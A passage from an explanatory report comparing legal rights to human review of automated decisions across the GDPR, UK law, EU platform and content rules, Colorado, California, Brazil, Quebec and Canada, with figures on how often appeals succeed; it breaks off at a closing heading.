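If the bank ignores the applicant's email or confirms the refusal without reading her evidence, she can complain to a data protection authority. Under Article 77, she can choose the authority where she lives or works, or where the breach took place. Complaining is normally free, and she doesn't need a lawyer.

The authority can order the bank to carry out the review properly, correct her data or stop deciding automatically. It cannot be expected to decide whether she should get €8,000, because it supervises data protection, not credit. The CJEU held in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach does not have to use its corrective powers if doing so is unnecessary, for instance because the organisation has already remedied the breach.

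If the authority does not tell her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, she can take the authority to court. She can also challenge its decision in court, as OQ did when the Hesse commissioner rejected her complaint about SCHUFA. The CJEU decided OQ's case in 2023 and held in a parallel case the same day that courts must review such decisions fully, not just check that the authority dealt with the complaint.

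She can also sue the bank directly, in the country where it is established or where she lives. In a Hungarian case in 2023, the CJEU confirmed that people can pursue a complaint and a lawsuit at the same time. A court can order the bank to give her a review, but is much less likely to order it to lend, because the GDPR regulates how the bank uses her data and does not entitle anyone to credit.

Article 82 entitles her to compensation if she can prove a breach, damage, and a causal link between them. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Distress can therefore count if she can show she suffered it. Later judgments added that compensation is meant to make good the damage, not to punish, and that an apology can sometimes be sufficient.

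Her financial loss might be small. If the refusal made her borrow €8,000 elsewhere for a year at 11% instead of 7%, repaying it all at the end, she paid €320 more in interest. To recover this from the bank, she would have to show that it would have lent to her if it had followed the law. The letter stating that she would have scored 610 without the debt is strong evidence of that. An applicant with the other bank's vague letter would first have to obtain the same information.

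She would also have to sue the right company. The credit agency supplied the wrong entry, and the bank may escape liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage. That defence is harder once she has emailed proof that the debt is not hers, because a bank that then leaves the refusal in place can no longer blame the agency alone.

Few people will hire a lawyer for a €320 dispute. Article 80 lets a non-profit organisation act for someone who authorises it, as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme did for the French Uber drivers. Collective cases make economic sense where one faulty rule has harmed many people in the same way, but less so for a one-off error such as a mixed-up phone bill.

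### The British rules since February 2026

Until 5 February 2026, the UK used the same three grounds as the EU. On that day, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now make significant decisions by software alone on almost any lawful basis for using personal data, as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C.

The difference is greatest for organisations that rely on their "legitimate interests". A letting agency, for example, has a legitimate interest in finding tenants who pay their rent. It may now reject applicants automatically if the applicants' interests do not outweigh its own, without asking for consent or showing that automation is necessary for a contract. Organisations still cannot base such decisions on the "recognised legitimate interests" that the same Act introduced for purposes such as preventing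 crime, which do not require them to weigh the interests of the people affected.

Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. The last three resemble Article 22(3) of the EU GDPR. The duty to provide information goes further, because the organisation has to explain each decision it has taken about someone, not just repeat the general description in its privacy notice. According to the ICO, a person refused a loan might need to know which data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. A bank in Britain would therefore have to send something close to the better of the two refusal letters without waiting for a request.

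The ICO expects organisations, when they announce a decision, to explain how to challenge it, and to apply the safeguards consistently, not at their discretion. The time limits are the same as in the EU. Since June 2026, British organisations have also had to have a procedure for data protection complaints and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

A stricter rule protects sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership. Under Article 22B, an organisation that bases a significant decision even partly on such data may automate it only with the person's explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The rule is close to Article 22(4) of the EU GDPR, which also requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A life insurer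 that wants software alone to refuse people because of their medical records will usually need their consent. A postcode is not sensitive data in itself, so the letting agency's software may well be free to use one even where it is a good guide to ethnic origin. Equality law still applies, but an applicant can rarely see a pattern of discrimination across the agency's decisions.

British ministers presented the change as a way to give organisations more confidence to automate. There is also a good argument that it protects people better. The old rule gave companies a reason to put an employee in front of a screen and call the result a human decision. A company that can automate openly has less reason to do this, and its customers gain a right to a review that they would not have had if the decision had been labelled human. Article 22C also covers decisions authorised by law, for which EU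 law leaves the safeguards to each legislature. If human checkers catch as few errors as the experiments suggest, carefully reviewing the decisions that people contest may also be more useful than glancing at every decision.

Digital rights groups opposed the change because it shifts work from organisations to the people they make decisions about. Under the old rule, the letting agency needed a legal ground before it could automate the decision. Now each rejected tenant has to read and understand the notice, spot the mistake and write in. Tenants who have poor English or work several jobs will do so less often. The agency also judges for itself whether its interests outweigh the tenant's, until somebody challenges it. Article 22D adds some uncertainty because it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. A broad definition would remove whole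 groups of decisions from the safeguards without a new Act of Parliament.

The argument for the change is strongest where a review can still correct the outcome. A bank that refused a loan in March can approve it in April. But a flat will have gone to someone else within a week, so a reviewer who replies on the thirtieth day can offer the rejected applicant only an explanation. In such cases, checking the decision before it takes effect is worth much more than a right to have it reviewed later, and the new rules give the letting agency less reason to make that check.

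### The EU's plan to rewrite Article 22

The EU is considering a smaller step in the same direction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would change the GDPR among other laws. (A separate part of the package became the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.)

The Commission wanted to make two changes to Article 22. The article would list the conditions under which an organisation may make a solely automated decision, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to one. The contract ground would also apply even if a human could have made the decision. This would settle the argument about the bank with 20 applications a day by allowing it to automate them all.

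National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to drop the new structure. EDRi's commentary *The Digital Omnibus*, from the same month, said the Commission's version would weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

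The second change remains in some form. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the draft of 21 May, again describes a right not to be subject to such decisions. But its recital 38 says that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods would be equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive one. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the draft mandate of 22 June, contains the same explanation.

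Such a rule would bind the courts if it stood in the article, but a recital would only guide them in interpreting "necessary", so a judge could still decide that a particular bank had no need to automate. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council's drafts in general shorten the law and lengthen the recitals, and so leave more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. People who like those strict readings will see this as an advantage.

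Under either version, the applicant would keep her rights to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the refusal. The June draft also keeps the restriction on sensitive data. It would excuse some small businesses from giving customers a privacy notice, but not those that make solely automated decisions. However, there would be fewer cases in which a bank has to involve a human before refusing someone. As in Britain, applicants would then depend more on the review, though only for decisions connected with a contract.

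Another amendment could affect the review itself. Organisations can already refuse or charge for requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission proposed extending this to people who abuse the right of access to their data for other purposes. In the Council's drafts, the extension covers requests under any GDPR right, including the right to human intervention, but only if the organisation can show that the person intended abuse. One of the drafts' examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Repeated requests would not automatically count as abusive, so the applicant could safely write again if the bank ignored her first email. The drafts would apply a similar test to complaints to the authorities.

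The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Ambassadors had failed to agree two weeks earlier, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The late changes he describes concerned trade secrets and a report on the burden for small companies. White's summary of the agreed position, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22. The June draft is therefore a reasonable guide to what governments want for automated decisions, although its wording may have changed before October.

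The Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating only when Parliament has its own position, which it did not have on 25 October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament paused its work because of disagreements inside its largest group, the European People's Party. In March, EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies, and a bank that relies on the contract ground must still be ready to explain why it needed software to decide alone.

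## How review rights differ between countries and sectors

Under the GDPR, people can request human review of certain solely automated decisions, usually with a reply within a month. Other laws differ on what triggers a review, whether anyone has to ask for it, who carries it out, how long it may take and what happens if the decision was wrong. The table compares two EU laws on online platforms with rules in Colorado, California, Brazil, Quebec and the Canadian federal government.

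| Law | What triggers the right | Automatic or on request | Who reviews | Deadline | If the decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | A significant decision about a platform worker that software makes or supports | A human must decide on suspensions and closures; review on request | The platform | Two weeks | Correct it or pay compensation, and prevent repeats |
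| EU Digital Services Act | A platform's decision on content or an account, with or without software | On request, for at least six months | Qualified staff must supervise; software may not decide alone | No fixed limit | Reverse it without undue delay |
| Colorado's 2026 act and rules | An adverse decision that software materially influenced | On request, if commercially reasonable | A trained person with authority to change it | 45 days | The reviewer can override it |
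| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision without human involvement | On request, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | A person who understands the output and can change the decision | 45 days, or up to 90 | The reviewer can overturn it |
| Brazil's data protection law | A solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | On request | No human required | None for the review | No specific duty |
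| Quebec's private-sector privacy law | An exclusively automated decision | On request | An employee able to review the decision | None | No specific duty |
| Canada's federal directive | A federal decision that software makes or helps make | A human must decide at the two highest impact levels; review through existing appeals | Depends on the appeal | Depends on the appeal | Depends on the appeal |

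### A courier's account

The algorithm rules in the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, protect people who get paid work through digital platforms, such as drivers, couriers and online translators, whether they are employees or self-employed. The text on EUR-Lex defines automated decision-making systems to include those that only support a decision. A platform therefore cannot avoid these rules by involving an employee in the decision, whereas it can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way if the employee's involvement is meaningful.

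Suppose a food delivery app flags a courier for fraud because her phone was three kilometres from the restaurant when she reported collecting an order. Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate her account. Limiting her access to orders counts as a restriction, so the platform may not leave that decision to software even if her account stays open. A human must make the decision whether or not she asks for one, and the platform cannot substitute a later review.

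The directive makes no exception for urgent cases, so a platform that wants to block a suspected fraudster at 2 a.m. now needs somebody on duty, even though software can do it within a second. The same applies when a passenger reports a dangerous driver.

The directive also doesn't specify what the human must read before deciding. An employee who confirms 400 suspensions a day arguably isn't deciding any of them, but a court would have to infer that from the directive, probably with help from the case law on Article 22. The directive does require platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Unlike the AI Act, it also protects these overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job.

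If the platform suspends the courier, it must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She can also discuss the facts with a contact person who has the training and authority for that role. If she is not satisfied, she can request a review, or a representative can do so where national law allows. The platform then has two weeks to send a precise, substantiated written reply. These rules would have helped the Uber driver whose case fell outside Article 22 because he had been interviewed.

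The right to a review also appears to cover smaller decisions. Article 11 lets workers challenge "the decisions referred to in paragraph 1", and that paragraph begins with the right to an explanation for any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports. A courier could therefore request a review of a drop in her orders as well as a suspension. One of the directive's recitals supports this reading by linking the review to both the written reasons and the explanation, though a platform might argue that only decisions requiring written reasons count.

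The article is titled "Human review" but does not specify who must conduct the review. It requires the platform to reply, and the employee who suspended the courier could apparently write that reply. National legislators can require a different reviewer because the directive sets only minimum standards.

The deadline for correcting a mistake is odd because it can fall before the deadline for replying to the courier's request for review. If a decision infringes her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it, but has two weeks from her request to reply. If the platform suspends her on 1 June and she requests a review on 10 June, the correction is due by 15 June and the reply by 24 June. Under the corresponding recital, the platform should simply correct the decision without undue delay, which makes more sense.

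If correction is no longer possible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. In either case it must take steps to avoid similar decisions, and if necessary change the system or stop using it. This duty goes further than the GDPR's right to a review, since one courier's complaint about faulty location data can oblige the platform to fix the problem for everyone. However, the duty to correct covers only decisions that infringe someone's rights, so a harsh decision may stand. If the courier really did report an order from three kilometres away, the platform may consider her explanation and still keep her off the platform.

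Article 11 does not apply to "business users", who have a separate complaints procedure under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries. A self-employed tutor who sells lessons to consumers through a platform may be a business user. Uber drivers probably are not, because the CJEU held in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service, and the 2019 regulation covers only information society services. The rule that a human must decide on suspensions also protects the tutor.

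### Late national laws

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Progress was slow in August, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Czech government had published a draft law and expected its main provisions to start on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Hungary had not started, according to *From gig to guarantee*, an undated article by the law firm CMS.

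These delays matter because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a Czech platform suspends a courier in mid-December, she cannot sue it for breaching Article 11. A court must interpret existing Czech law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim damages from the state for its delay. Otherwise she must rely on the GDPR.

A law passed on time may still do little about algorithms if its drafters concentrate on other matters. *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary in Internet Policy Review, argues that debate in Germany has increasingly narrowed to questions of legal classification. The directive's presumption that many platform workers are employees certainly costs platforms more than replying to a review request within two weeks, but a legislature that simply copied Article 11 would leave open who conducts the review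 and when the correction is due. DLA Piper says the German government does not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, so a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software would not benefit.

### Complaints about posts and accounts

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a regulation, so it binds companies without any national law. Since February 2024 it has applied to online platforms in general, including social networks, app stores and marketplaces. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules unless they run one of the very large platforms.

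If a social network closes a photographer's account because its software mistook beach photos for pornography, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the network to tell her why and whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain electronically and free of charge. She can also complain if the network hides her posts, stops her earning money from them, or rejects her report about someone else's post.

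The photographer has this right to complain whether software, a moderator or both closed her account, so she does not have to prove, as she might under Article 22 of the GDPR, that the moderator's involvement was a sham.

The DSA allows software to make the original decision, but Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. Software can still sort complaints, translate them or recommend an answer. A person must contribute to each decision, though a moderator who has to close 60 complaints an hour may contribute very little. The article sets no minimum time per complaint and does not require the moderator to be independent of the team that made the original decision.

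The platform has no fixed deadline either, but it must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary manner, and restore the photographer's account without undue delay if she has sufficient grounds. A platform with millions of complaints needs some flexibility, but a photographer who finds her clients through the network could lose much of her income if a review takes a month, even if that counts as timely.

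If she loses, she can go to an independent dispute settlement body that a national authority has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide and can charge her only a nominal fee, if any. The platform pays the body's fees if she wins, and usually if she loses. The body's decision does not bind the platform, so she may still have to go to court. Still, very few people who have been refused a loan or a job interview can get an outsider to examine the decision so cheaply.

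### Colorado

Colorado's new law, Senate Bill 26-189, covers decisions in which a person and an automated system both take part. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). It replaced a 2024 law on AI that never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new act as much narrower, because it omits the earlier law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. It mainly requires that people be told about decisions that went against them and be allowed to respond.

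The act applies to technology that uses personal data to make, guide or assist a "consequential" decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These decisions concern lending, housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance, and essential government services. The technology must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The act does not exempt small organisations or non-profits.

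If an organisation refuses someone or offers them materially worse terms, it must tell them within 30 days what it decided and what part the system played. They can ask for their data, correct factual errors, and obtain "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, consider available relevant evidence, and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision.

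The state's attorney general had to turn this into detailed rules. The 11 August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required, whenever feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not report to the person who had. Managers could not steer the reviewer, and the organisation had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The applicant would receive reasons that addressed her own evidence, and the organisation would record the reviewer's identity and training, the time of the review, the evidence available, and a written justification. This is almost exactly what the ombudsman in the housing benefit case would need.

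The draft would have helped the applicant whose file included another woman's debt. If the bank had not obtained the entry from her and had no documents to support it, her word would have been enough to establish that it was wrong. She could then have asked the bank to repeat the decision with correct data.

No other law in the table limits the right to cases where a review is "commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, an organisation would weigh factors such as the harm, whether it could be reversed, the cost of a review, and its own size. It would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, the draft presumed a review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

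Two of the draft's examples show how much the limit could matter. In one, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its data include rental violations, but the data don't show that an investigation cleared him of some of them. Because he could lose his home, the company would normally have to consider his evidence. In the other, a shop's software rejects a customer's application for a store card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the cut-off, and does not have to examine the evidence behind the score.

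The review in the card example is close to just running the model again. A store card matters less than a home, and a shop can hardly spend an hour reviewing each card decision. But the reviewer does not have to look for mistakes, so a customer whose low score resulted from one would have to find and correct it herself.

The draft also stated that automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in the review. This is stricter than the UK regulator's draft guidance, which allows software to help as long as a person decides. The ban is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which allowed a malfunctioning system's decision to be reviewed by fixing the system and repeating the process. Presumably the reviewer could run the repaired system but not use a different one to assess the applicant's objections.

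### Who must prove what the score did

The hardest argument in the rulemaking was over when a system had influenced a decision. The October draft presumed material influence if the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation. A recruiter who reviewed the software's output but reached the same conclusion on independent grounds would still trigger the presumption.

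Crenshaw also argued that the rule removed an incentive to involve people, which is the main objection to extending review rights to AI-assisted decisions. Colorado responds to this objection by letting the organisation rebut the presumption that an AI output influenced the decision. Staney (2026) reports in a recruitment newsletter, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, that the attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. As Staney quotes them, the rules presume influence when someone reviewed an output such as a score or ranking before or during the decision. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently examined substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority.

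One example in Colorado's rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it by documenting her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top name on the list. The rules in effect impose the burden of proof that Uber failed to meet in Amsterdam.

An employer can also rebut the presumption by showing that it decided against the system's output. This is reasonable evidence that staff feel free to disagree with the system, but a company might encourage a few harmless overrides just to have them on record.

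The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but people in Colorado may have to wait before anyone enforces it. In early December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. The National Law Review reports that a federal court paused enforcement on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of the attorney general and the AI company xAI, which had challenged the 2024 law. The publication expects the new act to make many of xAI's claims irrelevant. Staney reports that the pause lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, organisations have 60 days to remedy a breach, and individuals gain no new right to sue.

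### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy act, also apply from 1 January 2027, but to fewer organisations and decisions. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must exceed one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Its system must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. The regulations do not cover a decision if a person understands the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A candidate whose interviewer carefully considers an AI score may therefore have a right to a review in Colorado but not in California.

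A business that automates a significant decision must normally let people opt out beforehand and offer them another process. It can instead offer an appeal afterwards to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and must consider what the consumer submits. As with other privacy requests, the business has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it needs an extension.

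A right to appeal will generally cost a business less than a right to opt out of automated decisions. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and refuses 2,000. If 5% of all applicants opt out, its staff must assess 500 applications from the beginning. If 5% of refused applicants appeal, staff must review only 100.

An appeal is probably also more useful for most applicants, because they can wait to see whether anything has gone wrong. Few people know in advance that a system will confuse them with somebody else. An opt-out is better for people who know they are unusual, such as a woman who has returned from ten years abroad with no recent credit history, because she can avoid a refusal instead of having to wait for one and then appeal. The business chooses which of the two to offer.

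Even this choice has exceptions. An employer need offer neither option if it uses the system only to assess candidates' ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. A rejected candidate can hardly tell whether the system meets those conditions, so the exception removes the review where she might have the most trouble finding an error. California's SB 947 does not provide a review in these cases, because it covers only discipline and dismissal.

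### Brazil, Quebec and Canada

Brazil's data protection law originally entitled people to have a natural person review a solely automated decision. A presidential measure removed the words "by a natural person" in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a form of human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it and Congress let the veto stand. Bolsonaro argued that the requirement would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable and would affect credit assessment.

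Article 20 still gives people a right to request a review, but a company can let software conduct it. A software review can help a borrower whose data were wrong, but it can do little for one whose explanation the system cannot consider. Either borrower can request information about the criteria behind the decision. If the company withholds this information as a trade secret, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

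In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that would restore, for high-risk systems, the right to human review that the 2018 measure removed. The Senate then sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies.

Quebec gives people a modest right that is relatively simple to use. Since September 2023, a business that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated processing has had to tell them so by the time it announces the decision. On request, it must explain the main reasons and factors behind the decision and say which personal information it used. It must also let the person submit observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. Public bodies have similar duties.

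The law does not limit this right to decisions with serious effects, so a customer who is automatically refused a discount does not have to argue that the refusal was significant. However, the law sets no deadline for the employee and no criteria for when they must change the decision. A business could therefore hear the customer and do nothing, but if it skips the hearing, it risks a penalty of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

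Canada's federal government starts from the harm a decision could do. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied since 2019 and which the Board last revised substantially in 2025, a department must assess a system before using it. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. It assigns each one an impact level:

| Level | Likely impact | Human involvement |
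|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system can decide |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system can decide |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human must make the final decision |

A department could therefore automate a routine permit but not a decision that might permanently separate a family. This keeps staff involved in the decisions whose harm a later review would be least able to repair. The weakness is that the department assesses its own system and saves much more money if the result is level II rather than level III. The directive requires departments to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least question an implausible level.

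The directive requires departments to tell people about any existing appeals, but it does not create a separate right to review. The quality of those appeals may vary between benefits. The directive is an internal government policy, so it does not bind provinces or private companies. A person affected by a decision can still ask the Federal Court to examine it under ordinary administrative law.

### What makes a right easier to use, and its cost

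A right to review is easiest for the affected person to use when it applies whether or not the decision was automated. The photographer can complain under the DSA without knowing anything about the network's software. However, the organisation must then answer complaints about human decisions too. Colorado's presumption is less burdensome, since a careful employer can rebut it, but the employer has to document its care. Seyfarth, another law firm, writes that the August draft would make human review "a staffed, documented process".

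Automatic human review helps people who would never complain, but it takes much more staff time than review on request. Suppose a delivery platform's software flags 10,000 accounts a month. If an employee spends ten minutes on each before deciding whether to suspend it, the reviews take about 1,670 hours, or the work of at least ten people. If the software suspended all the accounts and 500 people asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would take 250 hours. The directive requires human review before every suspension because even a brief wrongful suspension costs a courier her income. The same requirement would be hard to justify for store card decisions.

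An independent reviewer is less likely to defend the first decision. Colorado's draft requires independence only where feasible, which is reasonable because a landlord with two employees cannot find an independent reviewer as easily as a large bank can. A small organisation could use an outside reviewer, similar to the dispute settlement bodies under the DSA, but even a $200 fee would be high for a dispute over a $300 deposit.

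Short deadlines cost an organisation little if it has enough trained staff, but they are expensive if it has to keep people available for sudden peaks. Deadlines matter less if the person affected keeps what she had during the review. Colorado's August draft required organisations to suspend an adverse outcome during the review where possible. Extending an existing tenant's lease for 45 days costs the landlord little if the tenant pays rent. Holding an empty flat for a rejected applicant for the same period would cost $2,700 at a rent of $1,800 a month, so "where possible" will probably protect existing tenants far more often than applicants.

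Giving specific reasons may bring the most benefit for its cost. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's October draft, contrasts "employment information" with a specific reason, such as having four months of experience on record when the job requires twelve. A candidate who receives the specific reason can point out that the system missed an earlier job. The employer already has the numbers, so adding them to the letter costs little.

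Tracing data back to their source is more expensive. The October draft required organisations to name each source, including their suppliers' sources. Crenshaw called this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and proposed naming only categories. The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months to prepare, while the privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw's objection is reasonable for distant sources that a company cannot identify. But an applicant with somebody else's debt on her file needs the name of the agency that supplied it, because the category "consumer reporting agency" does not tell her where to write to have the error corrected.

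## How often people ask for review and how often it changes the decision

Most rights to human review depend on a request, so a wrong decision usually stands unless the person affected challenges it. The loan applicant whose file contained another woman's phone bill wrote to her bank within days, but many people in her position would not.

### The share of errors that a right on request corrects

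Before a review on request can correct a wrong decision, the person must receive proper notice, she must ask for the review, and the reviewer must change the decision. Among people with wrong decisions, let *n* be the share who receive proper notice, *a* the share of those who ask, and *s* the share of those who succeed. The share of wrong decisions that the right corrects is:

*n* × *a* × *s*

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people. It properly notifies 800 of them (80%) of their right to a review. Of those, 80 (10%) ask for one, and 64 of the 80 (80%) get their loan. Reviews therefore correct 6.4% of the wrong refusals.

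These values are only illustrative. If reviewers never made a mistake, or if everyone were notified, the share would rise only to 8%. If twice as many people asked for review, it would rise to 12.8%. The share can never exceed the smallest of the three factors, so even excellent reviewers will correct few errors if hardly anyone asks.

Published statistics cannot be used directly in this formula. They count everyone who appeals, including people who were correctly refused, because usually nobody has established which refusals were wrong.

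### Denials of medical care in the United States

Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part, or about 380,000, which is 9% of all denials. About 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

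KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so these figures don't show how many people asked for review. They also don't show that the Medicare Advantage rate fell from 80.7%, because the two analyses cover different sets of insurers and requests.

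Both datasets mix automated and human decisions. Insurers use AI to review some requests, and *Variation in medical claim denials* mentions class actions that accuse national insurers of using algorithms to wrongly deny claims. But the statistics do not show whether software or an employee made a particular denial, so they are evidence of how people use appeals, not of how often AI is wrong.

In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, reviewed a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts examined the files, and doctors read the medical records in some of them. The office estimated that 13% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules. Within three months, insurers had reversed some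 of these, which made up 3% of all denials.

Insurers had therefore corrected about three in 13 of the wrong denials, or 23%. They had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that was appealed, so *s* was 100% for these patients, and the remaining errors were the ones nobody had appealed. The sample was small, so 23% is a rough figure, but it is well above 6.4%. This is perhaps because a patient has a doctor who knows the rules and can file the appeal for her, while a rejected job candidate rarely has such help.

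### Complaints to online platforms

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for complaints to platforms under the Digital Services Act and for disputes taken to independent bodies. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures in the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one dispute body, which handles cases about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller networks.

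| Route | Period | Cases | Result against the platform | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% | European Commission |
| Complaint to the platform | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% | Maynard |
| Dispute bodies | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
| Dispute bodies | July–December 2025 | 7,770 decisions | 85.5% | Maynard |
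| Appeals Centre, after it saw the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 decisions | 59% | Appeals Centre Europe |

None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by moderators. The 39.1% also leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not report their outcomes. Reversal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

Hardly anyone goes on to a dispute body. In the second half of 2025, people submitted 14,989 disputes, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided.

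The 85.5% overstates how often independent reviewers disagree with the platforms. When a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide for the user by default, and 72% of its decisions were of this kind. The centre started accepting disputes over suspended accounts in June 2025 and received more than 5,000 eligible ones by the following March, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. These cases without content probably explain much of the rise from 52% to 85.5% within a year. The centre overturned only 35% of the suspensions it could examine.

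A successful challenge may also change nothing, because the dispute bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms. Courthouse News reports that Meta had carried out about 100 of the centre's reversals by August 2025. The formula therefore needs a fourth factor here, the share of successful challenges that the organisation acts on. If the bank in the example carried out only half of its reviewers' reversals, review would correct 3.2% of its errors.

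### No count of Article 22 requests

No authority appears to publish how many people request human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, or how many of those requests succeed. The GDPR does not require organisations to report these numbers, whereas the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report complaints and their outcomes.

The nearest substitute for data on review requests is the European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019), a survey of 27,524 people across the EU in March 2019, ten months after the GDPR took effect. In it, 41% had heard of a right to have a say when decisions are automated, and 8% said they had used it. By comparison, 65% knew of the right to access their data, and 18% had used it.

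The 8% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all respondents, most of whom may never have received a significant automated decision. It also seems high for a right that was so new and little known, and some people may have counted an ordinary complaint to a company. The survey did not ask whether anything changed as a result.

### What a reversal rate can show

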